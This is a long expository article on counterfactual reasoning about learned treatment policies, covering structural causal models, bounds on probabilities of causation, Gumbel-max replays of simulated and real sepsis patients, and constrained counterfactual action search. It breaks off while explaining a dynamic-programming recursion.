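# Counterfactual explanations of a learned policy for one patient or one flight

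## What it means to ask what would have happened to one individual

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to data by a computer, that takes in the present situation and returns what to do next. Researchers have built such policies for treating patients with sepsis, a condition in which an infection causes organ failure, and for keeping aircraft apart in the air. A counterfactual explanation of a policy starts from one completed case, a single patient or a single flight, and describes how that case would have gone under other decisions. Lawyers and hospital reviewers have long reasoned this way about human decisions. Doing it by computation requires making the assumptions explicit, and data cannot check some of them.

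An elderly patient in fairly good health was admitted to an American hospital with low blood sodium. On the fourth day the patient ran a fever, then became confused. The staff did not start antibiotics until bacteria had grown in the blood cultures, and the patient died. *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019) lists the case among the deaths that better care would definitely, or with moderate likelihood, have prevented. Suppose the hospital also had a learned policy, trained on the records of earlier patients, but nobody consulted it. A reviewer could ask three different questions.

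The reviewer can find out what the policy would have done on the evening of the fever just by entering the patient's recorded condition and reading the recommendation. Later choices are harder to work out, because the patient's condition would have differed from the record by then, and the policy's choices would depend on a condition that nobody observed.

The main question here, and the source of nearly all the difficulty, is what would have happened to this patient under different treatment. Earlier antibiotics might have saved the patient's life, or the patient might have died of the infection anyway.

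One can ask what change in the patient's condition would have changed the policy's recommendation. For example, the policy might have withheld antibiotics if the patient's temperature had been half a degree lower. Anyone with access to the policy can find out by varying its input. The result describes the policy and has no bearing on whether the patient could have lived.

Clinicians do judge what would have happened to an individual patient under different care. In the study by Rhee and colleagues, reviewers read the records of 568 patients who had died in six hospitals or left them for hospice care. They found sepsis in 300 and rated how preventable each of those deaths was on a six-point scale. They judged 11 definitely or moderately likely to have been preventable and another 25 possibly so. It is hard to know how far to trust such ratings. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable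 deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100 for the probability that standard care would have let the patient survive to discharge. Reliability was 0.14 for a single reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging makes the ratings more consistent, but nobody can check their accuracy because the true answer is unknown.

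A doctor can compare two migraine drugs by prescribing one this month and the other the next, but can't try a second treatment on a patient who has died. A randomised trial gives each participant only one of the treatments, so nobody sees both outcomes in the same person. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) write in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* that testing a learned policy directly on patients, to see whether more of them live, would be "both risky and unethical". Courts still require an answer. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the claimant in a malpractice case has to show that the patient would have escaped the injury "but for" the lapse in care.

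### Policies, paths and hidden noise

Most of the computational work describes treatment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which for a patient might be combinations of measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate, and a set of actions, such as giving antibiotics or fluids. It also has a probability for each starting state and a reward for each action in each state, which encodes what the designers want. Its core is a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that the next state is s′ when the present state is s and the action is a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns one action to each state. An observed path records the states and actions of one episode in order.

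The table P(s′ | s, a) gives the share of patients in state s who recover with antibiotics and the share who recover without them. It does not show whether the same patients would recover in both cases, which we need to know to answer a question about one individual.

A structural causal model (SCM) replaces the table with an equation: next state = f(state, action, noise). The noise term stands for everything that affects the outcome but is missing from the recorded state, such as the strain of the bacterium or an undiagnosed heart weakness. The state, action and noise together fully determine the next state, so all the randomness is in the noise. A modeller can then hold the noise fixed and vary the action.

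In the simplest case, doctors have two drugs, A and B, for one disease. In a perfect, very large randomised trial, 40 per cent of patients die on A and 20 per cent die on B. Asking what would have happened to one individual means asking whether a particular patient who died on A would have lived on B.

In one SCM that fits the trial, each patient has a hidden number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, where a low number means frailty. Drug A kills everyone whose number is below 0.4, and drug B kills everyone below 0.2. Counterfactual inference in this model takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

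The modeller first infers the noise from what happened. The patient died under A, so the hidden number must be below 0.4, and all values in that range are equally likely. The modeller then replaces A with B and keeps everything else, including the hidden number, the same. Finally, the modeller replays the case. Patients whose number is below 0.2 die on B, and that is half of the remaining range, so the probability that this patient would have lived on B is 0.5.

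For a new patient with the same disease who has not yet been treated, the hidden number could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of surviving on B is 0.8. This is an interventional probability, the probability of an outcome for a new case in a given state if a doctor takes a given action. The 0.5 is a counterfactual probability, the probability that the outcome would have occurred in the case already observed if the action had been different. In this model, the two differ because a death under A is evidence that the patient was frailer than average, and frail patients do worse on B too. The interventional probabilities are the right ones for choosing the next patient's drug, and B's 0.8 is better than A's 0.6 whatever the noise is. The counterfactual probability matters for blame, audit, and explaining what went wrong.

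When a path contains many decisions, the procedure runs once for each recorded step. The modeller infers the noise at time t from the observed move out of state s<sub>t</sub> under action a<sub>t</sub> into state s<sub>t+1</sub>, then works out which state would have followed from a different state and action with the same noise. The state has to vary as well as the action because, once a changed decision has altered the patient's condition, every later step of the replay starts from a state that the real patient was never in.

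### Two drugs and one death

The frailty model is not the only one consistent with the trial. Another model keeps the same rule for drug A but has B kill everyone whose hidden number is above 0.8, perhaps because robust patients have a strong immune system and B provokes it into a fatal reaction. This model also has 40 per cent of patients dying under A and 20 per cent under B, but the three steps now give a different result. The dead patient's number is below 0.4, and B kills nobody in that range, so the patient would certainly have lived under B. The two models match on every figure the trial could produce, yet this patient's probability of surviving under B is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

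Counting types of patient shows the whole range of possible answers. With two drugs and two outcomes, there are only four types: those who would die under either drug, those who would die under A but live under B, those who would live under A but die under B, and those who would live under either. The hidden number, or any other noise term, however complicated, only assigns each patient to one of these types.

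At the trial's death rates, 40 of every 100 patients would die under drug A and 20 would die under drug B. If *d* of the 100 would die under either drug, then 40 − *d* would die under A alone, 20 − *d* would die under B alone, and 40 + *d* would live under either. The trial doesn't determine *d*, which can be anything from 0 to 20 because no group can have fewer than zero members. The probability that a patient who died on A would have lived on B is therefore (40 − *d*)/40, which ranges from 0.5 when *d* is 20 to 1 when *d* is 0.

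| Patients out of 100 | B never kills anyone whom A would have spared | Response to A tells nothing about response to B | Nobody would die under both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die under either drug | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Would die under A, live under B | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Would live under A, die under B | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Would live under either drug | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Deaths under A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
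| Deaths under B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a patient who died under A would have lived under B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The middle column gives 0.8, the same figure as for a new patient. Anyone who applies the trial result to the dead patient is therefore assuming that dying on A is no evidence about how that person would have fared on B. That is hard to believe for two drugs against the same disease.

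The left-hand column rests on monotonicity, the arguably more reasonable assumption that B never kills anyone who would have survived under A. The third type is then empty, so 20 − *d* is zero, *d* is 20, and the answer is exactly 0.5. This assumption is the most favorable to B, yet it gives the lowest chance that B would have saved this patient. That is because all 20 patients who die under B must then be patients who would also die under A, and the dead patient may easily be one of them.

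Oberst and Sontag describe monotonicity as plausible but untestable, which is right for this trial. Trial results can sometimes refute the assumption, as they would have here if more patients had died under B than under A. But results that are consistent with monotonicity, as these are, are equally consistent with its being false.

### Two sources of doubt

The gap between 0.5 and 1 arises because many SCMs fit the same MDP and nobody knows which is the true one. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calls this causal uncertainty and distinguishes it from statistical uncertainty, which comes from estimating the MDP's probabilities from limited data.

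In the two-drug case, none of the range from 0.5 to 1 comes from statistical uncertainty, because the trial was assumed to have none. Suppose instead that the trial had only 100 patients in each group. The usual 95 per cent intervals would put the death rate between about 30 and 50 per cent for A and between about 12 and 28 per cent for B. If the true rates were 30 per cent for A and 28 per cent for B, the lower limit on the chance that B would have saved the patient would drop from 0.5 to about 0.07. With 10,000 patients in each group, the same calculation gives about 0.47. A large enough trial would bring the lower limit arbitrarily close to 0.5, but the range from 0.5 to 1 would remain however large the trial was.

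Both doubts apply to the septic patient. In an example from Lally and colleagues, a model learned from data implies that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome, so an analyst might conclude that the dose made the difference. But other transition probabilities that fit the data equally well may imply that the bad outcome would have occurred whatever the dose at that step. Even if the probabilities were known exactly, another SCM that fits them could reverse the conclusion.

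### What data can and cannot narrow

Balke and Pearl (2013) used the method of counting types in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a conference paper from 1994. In their example, Bob goes to a party 90 per cent of the time when Ann goes, and stays away 90 per cent of the time when she stays away. One evening both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If his lapses come from illness or unfinished work, the probability that he would have come is 90 per cent. If they come only from anger, which makes him do the exact opposite of what Ann does, the probability is 100 per cent, because he did the same as she did that evening and so cannot have been angry. In general, Balke and Pearl give each response type an unknown share of the population, write the known probabilities as linear equations in those shares, and have a computer find the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities the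 equations allow. When the counterfactual probability is itself linear in the shares, this search is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation with a guaranteed solution.

Their main example, a fictitious lawsuit, shows how much an individual answer can differ from the average one. The firm that markets an antacid posts free samples to a tenth of the households in a city. Analysis of the data proves that taking the antacid lowers the risk of an ulcer by at least 15 percentage points on average. Mr Smith, the plaintiff, received a sample, took it and got an ulcer. The bounds show that at most 7 per cent of people with this same history would have developed an ulcer had they not taken the antacid. The same data therefore imply that the antacid helps the population on average and very probably harmed Mr Smith.

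Later writers call such quantities probabilities of causation. For the patient who died, the relevant one is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that someone who took the drug and died would have lived without it. In *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the tightest bounds possible if we assume only that nothing hidden influenced who took which drug. Let *a* be the death rate under the drug taken and *b* the death rate under the alternative. The lower limit is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, or 0 if *b* is larger than *a*. The upper limit is (1 − *b*)/*a*, or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, the limits are 0.5 and 1, which match the count above.

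Courts have often held a product responsible for a harm when it more than doubles the risk, taking this to mean that the product "more probably than not" caused the harm. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity must exceed one half if the risk more than doubles, but may also exceed one half when the risk rises by less, so the rule is conservative. For the two-drug patient, death is exactly twice as common under A as under B, so a claim on the patient's behalf would just fail the test, although B might have been certain to save that patient.

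Records of what people chose for themselves can sometimes settle what a trial leaves uncertain. In another invented case from Tian and Pearl, 16 in every thousand trial patients die on a painkiller and 14 in every thousand die without it. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug. Of those who choose it, 2 in every thousand die, compared with 28 in every thousand of those who avoid it. Since the avoiders are half the population, their deaths amount to 14 per thousand patients overall. The trial shows that 14 per thousand would also die if nobody took the drug. The avoiders account for all of those deaths, so no one who chose the drug would have died without it. Mr A, who chose it and died, would therefore have lived without it, with probability 1 apart from sampling error. Applying the usual excess-risk formula to the trial data alone would have given a probability of 0.125.

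Mr B, in the same example, avoided the drug and survived, and is now thinking of starting it. His estimated risk of death on the drug is 0.2 per cent based on the death rate among users and 1.6 per cent based on the trial. Neither figure is right for him, because his survival without the drug is evidence about what type of patient he is. The bounds on his risk are 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. Using a counterfactual to predict his future risk requires the extra assumption that his hidden susceptibility stays the same from one period to the next. Tian and Pearl think this is reasonable for a patient's genes and physical make-up, but less so for an economy, where new shocks keep occurring.

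Tian and Pearl say that their figures for Mr A are contrived, and the method works only because terminally ill patients avoided the drug for reasons not recorded in the data. Lally and colleagues study an MDP in which no such hidden factor influences treatment. Under that assumption, hospital records give the same information as a trial would, so they do not close the gap.

All these results concern two treatments and two outcomes. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, extend the bounds to any number of each. In one of their examples, a man takes a course at institute A, fails to find a job, and wonders whether he would have found one after attending institute B or C. The probability is between 0.720 and 1 for B and between 0 and 0.042 for C, so his chance was clearly better at B. In another example, a cancer patient wants the probability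 that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure him. It lies between 0 and 0.099. Li and Pearl infer that he should not consider radiation, but this does not follow, because the low number is the probability that all three things are true of him together. In the same invented trial, radiation cured 189 patients out of 300, against 29 for chemotherapy and 7 for surgery. Li and Pearl also caution that only their bound for a single alternative treatment, the kind used in the job-seeker's case, is as tight as possible.

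For the two-valued case, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by using whatever parts of the causal structure an analyst knows, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how many subjects a study needs.

A septic patient is a harder case than any of these because there are many possible states and a decision every few hours. Tian and Pearl warned that their measures are too crude for causes that work through several stages. According to Lally and colleagues, bounds like Li and Pearl's are often very wide in an MDP, sometimes running from 0 to 1, and the looseness compounds from one step to the next. Monotonicity cannot be applied directly, because it applies to an outcome with two values, and a patient's next state may take hundreds. When Oberst and Sontag turned to sepsis, they knew of no counterpart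 to monotonicity for outcomes with many values, so they proposed the Gumbel-max SCM, which yields a single counterfactual probability.

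## A simulated sepsis patient and a policy that looked safe

Since a hospital can't safely test a learned policy on patients, it must judge the policy from old records, and the statistical methods for doing so can go badly wrong. Oberst and Sontag proposed also looking at individual patients. A computer would work out how each recorded patient would have fared under the new policy and pick out those whose computed outcomes differed most from their recorded ones. A doctor would then read their charts and decide whether the computed outcomes were believable. Oberst and Sontag tried this on a simulated ward, where they knew the truth and could hide part of it from the learner.

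### The simulated ward

Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose. Each sign takes one of a few levels, such as low, normal or high. At every step the doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and every treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Death scores −1, discharge scores +1, and an episode that reaches neither within 20 steps scores 0. Ozoemelam, Lau and Dong later extended the simulator to the question of where in the health system a patient should be treated.

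Oberst and Sontag used the simulator's true probabilities to compute the best treatment for every state, where each state included diabetes and glucose. The simulated doctor followed these treatments in all but a random 5 per cent of decisions. They recorded 1,000 episodes, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, which cut the number of states from 1,440 to 144. From these records they estimated an MDP by counting how often each state followed each combination of state and action. The new policy was the best one for that estimated MDP.

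Oberst and Sontag assumed that any action the doctor had never tried in a given state would kill the patient. The new policy therefore took only actions that the doctor had taken at least once in the same recorded state. Despite this apparently sensible precaution, the policy was still likely to do worse than the doctor, because it was learned from limited data with two variables missing. Oberst and Sontag built in this fault to see whether anyone could find it from the records.

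### Replaying a step with Gumbel noise

Many SCMs also fit the same MDP when there are more than two outcomes, as Oberst and Sontag show with an example of four possible next states. The states have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the doctor's action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under an alternative. A simple way to turn noise into a next state is to lay four intervals of these lengths end to end between 0 and 1, draw a number uniformly from that range, and choose the state whose interval contains it.

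A patient who moved to state 2 must have had a number between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that range belongs entirely to state 3 if the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and entirely to state 4 if they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The order has no effect on the probabilities, so no data could be evidence for one order over the other. Oberst and Sontag find it hard to accept that a patient who landed in state 2 would have landed in state 3 instead, because the alternative action leaves state 2 exactly as likely as before and makes state 3 less likely.

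Their condition of counterfactual stability rules this out. If outcome *i* occurred, outcome *j* could have replaced it only if *p′<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* is greater than *p′<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p* is an outcome's probability under the action taken and *p′* is its probability under the alternative. In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the patient either stays in state 2 or moves to state 4. Oberst and Sontag prove that the condition implies monotonicity when there are two treatments and two outcomes.

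The Gumbel-max SCM is an equation that satisfies the condition for any number of outcomes:

next state = the *j* with the largest value of log P(*j* | *s*, *a*) + *g<sub>j</sub>*

Each possible next state *j* has its own noise term, *g<sub>j</sub>* = −log(−log *u<sub>j</sub>*), where *u<sub>j</sub>* is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. This gives *g<sub>j</sub>* a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the equation selects state *j* with probability exactly P(*j* | *s*, *a*), so it can reproduce any MDP with a finite set of states.

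Two inequalities show that the equation is counterfactually stable. If *i* occurred, then log *p<sub>i</sub>* + *g<sub>i</sub>* was larger than log *p<sub>j</sub>* + *g<sub>j</sub>*. For *j* to occur in the replay, log *p′<sub>j</sub>* + *g<sub>j</sub>* has to be larger than log *p′<sub>i</sub>* + *g<sub>i</sub>*. The noise is the same both times, so it cancels when we add the inequalities, leaving the condition that *p′<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* exceeds *p′<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*.

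The record shows which state had the largest total but not the noise, which the program has to infer. The crude way is to draw sets of noise at random and discard every set that would have led to a different state. This wastes many draws when the recorded state was unlikely. A faster way works because the largest total has the same distribution whichever state attains it. The program draws that total first and assigns it to the recorded state, then draws the other totals from Gumbel distributions truncated at that value. It subtracts the recorded action's log-probabilities to get the noise, adds those of the alternative action, and finds which state now has the largest total.

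In the two-drug trial, whether a patient dies on a given drug depends only on the noise for dying minus the noise for living. A patient dies on A if this difference is above log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which is true of 40 per cent of patients, and on B if it is above log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, which is true of 20 per cent. Everyone who would die on B would therefore die on A, and they make up half of those who die on A. The patient who died on A thus had a 0.5 chance of living if given B, the same as under monotonicity.

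When there are more outcomes, stability alone doesn't determine the counterfactual probabilities. In the example with four next states, the Gumbel-max SCM gives the patient a 77 per cent chance of staying in state 2 and a 23 per cent chance of moving to 4. But other SCMs for the same two actions also satisfy stability, including one in which the patient certainly stays and one in which the patient certainly moves. The 77 per cent comes from the choice of Gumbel noise, and any figure from 0 to 100 would fit the intuition that led Oberst and Sontag to stability.

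### Dividing a policy's gain among patients

Oberst and Sontag use the replays to break down a new policy's expected gain, which is its expected reward minus that of the policy that produced the records. They prove that this gain equals the average, over recorded episodes, of the replayed reward minus the recorded reward. This holds because changing the policy changes the actions but not the noise. The noise inferred from one episode is specific to that episode, but the noise pooled over all episodes has its original distribution, so the new policy's average replayed reward equals its ordinary expected reward.

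In the two-drug example, suppose 100 patients take drug A and 40 die. Under the Gumbel-max SCM, drug B would have saved 20 of those who died and harmed none of the survivors. Under the SCM where B sets off a fatal reaction in robust patients, it would have saved all 40 but killed 20 of the survivors. The net gain is 20 lives in both cases. The choice of SCM therefore doesn't affect the estimated gain of a policy, but it does determine which patients that gain is attributed to, and so whose charts the doctor is asked to read.

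One could also simulate a fresh stay under the new policy from a patient's initial condition, without an SCM. In the slides for their talk, Oberst and Sontag argue that this comparison is unfair. For example, a patient with an infection receives antibiotics and has a drug reaction, and the new policy would also have given antibiotics. In a fresh simulation the infection might simply clear, and the new policy would look better only because its patient was luckier. The replay keeps the drug reaction because the state and action were the same, and it departs from the record only after the new policy chooses a different action.

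The researchers replayed each of the 1,000 episodes five times. They then sorted the patients into nine groups by their recorded outcome (death, discharge or neither) and their most common outcome in the replays. In about 10 per cent of the episodes, the patient died in the record but was most often discharged in the replays. Each of these episodes amounts to a claim that the new policy would probably have saved that patient, which a doctor can check against the chart.

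### What the estimates missed

Before reading any charts, an analyst would normally estimate the new policy's average performance from data gathered under another policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. One common method, weighted importance sampling, keeps the recorded episodes but gives more weight to those in which the doctor acted as the new policy would have. Another runs the new policy in the learned MDP and averages the simulated rewards. Oberst and Sontag compared both estimates with the policy's true average performance, which they found by running it in the real simulator. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions of the whole experiment, with the range that covers 95 per cent of the results.

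| Average reward per episode | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, as recorded | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| New policy, reweighting the episodes it was learned from | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| New policy, reweighting 1,000 other episodes | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| New policy, simulated in the learned MDP | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
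| New policy, true reward | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

With the two variables hidden, the learned MDP scores the new policy at 0.81 and the doctor at 0.31. In fact, more of the new policy's patients die than go home. Reweighting fresh episodes gives less optimistic estimates, but they range over almost the whole scale from −1 to 1, so a single analysis could have given almost any value. Averaging the counterfactual replays gives a result about as optimistic as the learned MDP's, as expected, because both estimate the same quantity from the same MDP.

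The missing glucose readings don't explain all of this. In the right-hand column, where nothing is hidden, the learned MDP still overstates the policy's reward by 0.77, compared with 1.08 when two variables are missing. A thousand episodes are too few for 1,440 states. The search for the best policy also tends to pick actions that did well in the records by luck, and evaluating the policy with the same MDP repeats the mistake. Oberst and Sontag name hidden variables and small samples as likely causes and say it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

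They then looked at a patient who had died but whom the new policy would supposedly have saved. All five replays matched the record for the first two steps, then diverged when the new policy stopped treatment, and ended in discharge. The patient's glucose, which was in the full record but missing from the MDP, was dangerously low at several of the later steps. The simulator requires all four vital signs to be normal for discharge. Because glucose problems are fairly rare, stopping treatment when the three vital signs in the MDP were normal had usually been followed by discharge.

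The doctor's skill may have made the error worse. The doctor could see glucose and would have had reason to keep treating patients whose glucose was abnormal, so the patients whose treatment stopped were probably more often those fit to leave. In the trimmed records, it then looks as if stopping treatment helps patients go home.

The Gumbel-max SCM can't correct for this. It uses independent noise at every step, so what the program infers about a patient from the noise at step 5 doesn't carry over to step 6. Diabetes lasts for the whole stay, but a replay treats its effects as unrelated bad luck at each step, and those effects disappear once the replayed patient leaves the recorded path.

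Inspecting one chart was enough here to reveal an assumption that the averages had hidden. But Oberst and Sontag knew that glucose was missing because they had removed it, and they could still find it in the record. A doctor reading a real chart has to notice the missing factor unaided, and can do so only if the chart includes it.

### Reading the charts of real patients

In his master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models*, Oberst (2019) used real hospital data to apply the procedure to a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues had published in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Clinician. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), with a clinician on the team, examined the same policy without the SCM in *Trajectory Inspection*. They rebuilt the policy from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and ran ordinary simulations from the patients' recorded states,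 which they called simpler to apply because it needs no extra causal assumptions.

They chose patients in two ways. One was to look for states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave. They found a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state no vasopressors and 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, hardly more than it takes to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

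The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom survived, whereas 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate as the usual one, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time.

The other way was to look for starting states from which the simulated patients did far better than the real ones. The patient they picked had collapsed, was found to have advanced lung cancer, and died of the cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulations he was alive 90 days later, and in two he left intensive care within four hours. The policy's treatment was to restrict fluids and vasopressors. The reviewers thought this very unlikely to have made much difference to a man with a large lung tumour, which the state did not include.

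Ji and colleagues then checked whether the oddities in these two cases were widespread. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 per cent of patients were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9 per cent in the recorded stays. This was partly because of a shortcut in preparing the data. The records stopped after 20 four-hour steps, and the original programmers had treated every patient still in intensive care at that point as if the stay had ended. The learned MDP therefore overestimated patients' chance of leaving at any moment, even when they were critically ill.

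This is better evidence for chart review than the simulated ward, because nobody planted the faults. It also weakens the case for the counterfactual part of the method, because plain simulation was enough to find serious errors in a published policy. A Gumbel-max replay would have had no information about the tumour, just as the earlier replay had none about diabetes. A replay is still better for questions about one particular patient, provided its SCM is right.

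### Other equations for the same data

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their equation from any other that reproduces the same probabilities. According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), even a learner that can experiment freely has this limitation when the question includes what actually happened. The researchers who followed Oberst and Sontag accepted this and looked for other grounds for choosing an equation.

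Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, treat the choice of SCM as an optimisation problem. For any two actions, choosing an SCM means choosing the share of each type of patient, as with the two drugs, but with more types. They prove that Gumbel-max doesn't in general choose the shares that let the most patients keep the outcome they had, though the number who keep it is always at least half the maximum. They also prove that once there are three outcomes, no single equation can reach the maximum for every pair of actions.

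They therefore let a computer learn the equation. In their main version, each patient belongs to a hidden group, drawn at random regardless of treatment, and they apply Gumbel-max within each group. The groups have different probabilities, which must average across groups to those of the MDP. With a single group, this is plain Gumbel-max. Training adjusts the groups to minimise a quantity the analyst chooses, usually the variance of the difference in reward between the two actions.

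On the sepsis simulator, with 20,000 episodes and one step at a time, the learned equations gave a lower variance than Gumbel-max. In a separate test with made-up probabilities and a reward that varied irregularly across outcomes, the learned equations reduced the variance from 0.50 to 0.21, and the lowest possible was 0.11. When the reward rose steadily from each outcome to the next, an old, simple rule that keeps patients in the same rank order gave a much lower variance than the learned equations, 0.60 against 2.00.

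Low variance helps when estimating an average effect from few samples, but it is a strange reason to believe something about one patient who has died. The learned equation depends on the rewards, so if the designers valued some outcome differently, the answer to what would have happened to that patient could change too. Lorberbom and colleagues concede that no experiment could confirm or reject such a choice of equation and that some will call it unprincipled. They reply that a modeller can build principles such as stability into the quantity to be minimised.

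Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, prefer to rely on expert knowledge of the subject. An epidemiologist may be sure that a risk factor never protects anyone from a disease, which is monotonicity again. In their example, this justifies rejecting a model that fits the data perfectly but implies that exposure would have protected half of the people who fell ill without it.

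Vlontzos and colleagues extend this to outcomes with many values, using a condition they call counterfactual ordering. The analyst ranks the treatments and the outcomes, and switching anyone to a higher-ranked treatment must then never lead to a lower-ranked outcome. They train a neural network under this constraint. The network represents the real and imagined cases side by side with shared noise, so the noise does not have to be inferred in a separate step. They object that the form of stability built into Gumbel-max may not suit subjects where experts have reason to expect something else.

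Oberst and Sontag's own example supports them. Suppose the four next states are grades of severity, from mild at 1 to grave at 4. The alternative action then generally makes patients worse, so we would expect some patients who were at grade 2 to have been at grade 3 under it, but stability forbids this. The Gumbel-max SCM also has some patients at grade 3 improving to grade 2 under the more harmful action. Whether the move from 2 to 3 is absurd or natural depends on whether the outcomes have an order, and probabilities don't contain that information. Sepsis states are hard to order, because a patient with low blood pressure and good oxygen is neither clearly better nor clearly worse off than one with good blood pressure and low oxygen.

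*Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (2022) instead makes its assumption about the noise, treating the hidden background as a categorical variable.

For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, show that a model can fit the data well and still give badly wrong counterfactuals. Let the noise *U* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the outcome with treatment be *U*. Without treatment, the outcome is *U* − 1 in one model and −*U* in another. In both models, untreated outcomes are uniform between −1 and 0. But for an untreated person with an outcome of −0.9, the first model gives 0.1 under treatment and the second gives 0.9.

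They prove that data determine the answer if the outcome is a single number that always rises with a single noise variable, a result they credit to earlier work by Lu and colleagues. This amounts to assuming that everyone keeps the same rank whatever the treatment. With two or more noise variables, the guarantee fails. Suppose the noise is a cloud of points scattered symmetrically around a centre. Rotating the cloud for only some treatments changes which person gets which outcome without changing the probabilities. Unlimited data, a known causal structure and the absence of hidden common causes do not restore the guarantee.

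Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also offer a check. The analyst trains a second model to fit the data as well as the first, but with counterfactuals that differ from the first model's as much as possible. In a case where theory guarantees a single answer, pushing for any difference made the fit worse. In a case with two noise variables, the fit didn't worsen until the difference was about as large as the treatment's average effect. A large difference is conclusive, because the two models fit the same records but give different counterfactuals for the same person. A small one is reassuring but not proof, because the check depends on how well the second model trains.

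## A course of therapy with a few decisions changed

Oberst and Sontag's replay applies a new policy from the first step, so treatment may differ from the recorded course at nearly every step. A clinician who compares the two paths can see that the outcome might have been better, but not which decisions made the difference. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, start from the clinician's own decisions and look for the few most worth changing. Their explanation is the sequence of actions that would have led to the best outcome among those that differ from the recorded sequence in at most *k* places. If a patient had twenty therapy sessions and *k* is 2, the explanation shows what the therapist could have done differently in at most two of them.

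Most earlier work on counterfactual explanations concerned single decisions, such as whether a customer gets a loan. An explanation might be how much less credit-card debt the customer would have needed to get it. Those explanations stay close to the real case, since a customer learns little from hearing that a much richer person would have got the loan. Tsirtsis and colleagues measure closeness by the number of changed actions and don't limit how far those changes can move the patient's condition from the record.

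### Counting changes in the replay

The search requires estimates of how this patient would have responded at each step, from any state the replay might reach. Tsirtsis and colleagues replay step *t* as Oberst and Sontag did, with 1,000 draws of noise, but for any state *s* and action *a*. The share of draws that lead to state *s′* is the counterfactual probability P<sub>t</sub>(s′ | s, a).

Doing this for every step, state and action gives the counterfactual MDP. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the ordinary MDP but a separate table of probabilities for each step, because the record contains different evidence about each step.

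A standard algorithm could find the best policy for this MDP if there were no limit on changes. With a limit, the best action also depends on how many changes have already been made in the replay, which can't be determined from the patient's condition. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore add the count to the state. Taking the recorded action leaves the count unchanged, and taking any other action raises it by one. Once the count reaches *k*, only the recorded actions are available.

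Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected total reward over the last *r* steps, starting in state *s* with *c* changes left. If a<sub>t</sub> is the recorded action at the current step, h is the larger of two values:

- keeping the recorded action: R(s, a<sub>t</sub>) + Σ P<sub>t</sub>(s′ | s, a<sub>t</sub>) × h(s′, r − 1, c)
- making the best change: the largest value, over all other actions *a*, of R(s, a) + Σ P<sub>t</sub>(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

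R is the reward, and the sums run over all next states. When *c* is 0, only the first option exists, and when no steps are left, h is 0. The program computes h for the last step, then works back one step at a time to the start. This method of solving smaller problems first and using their results to solve larger ones is called dynamic programming.

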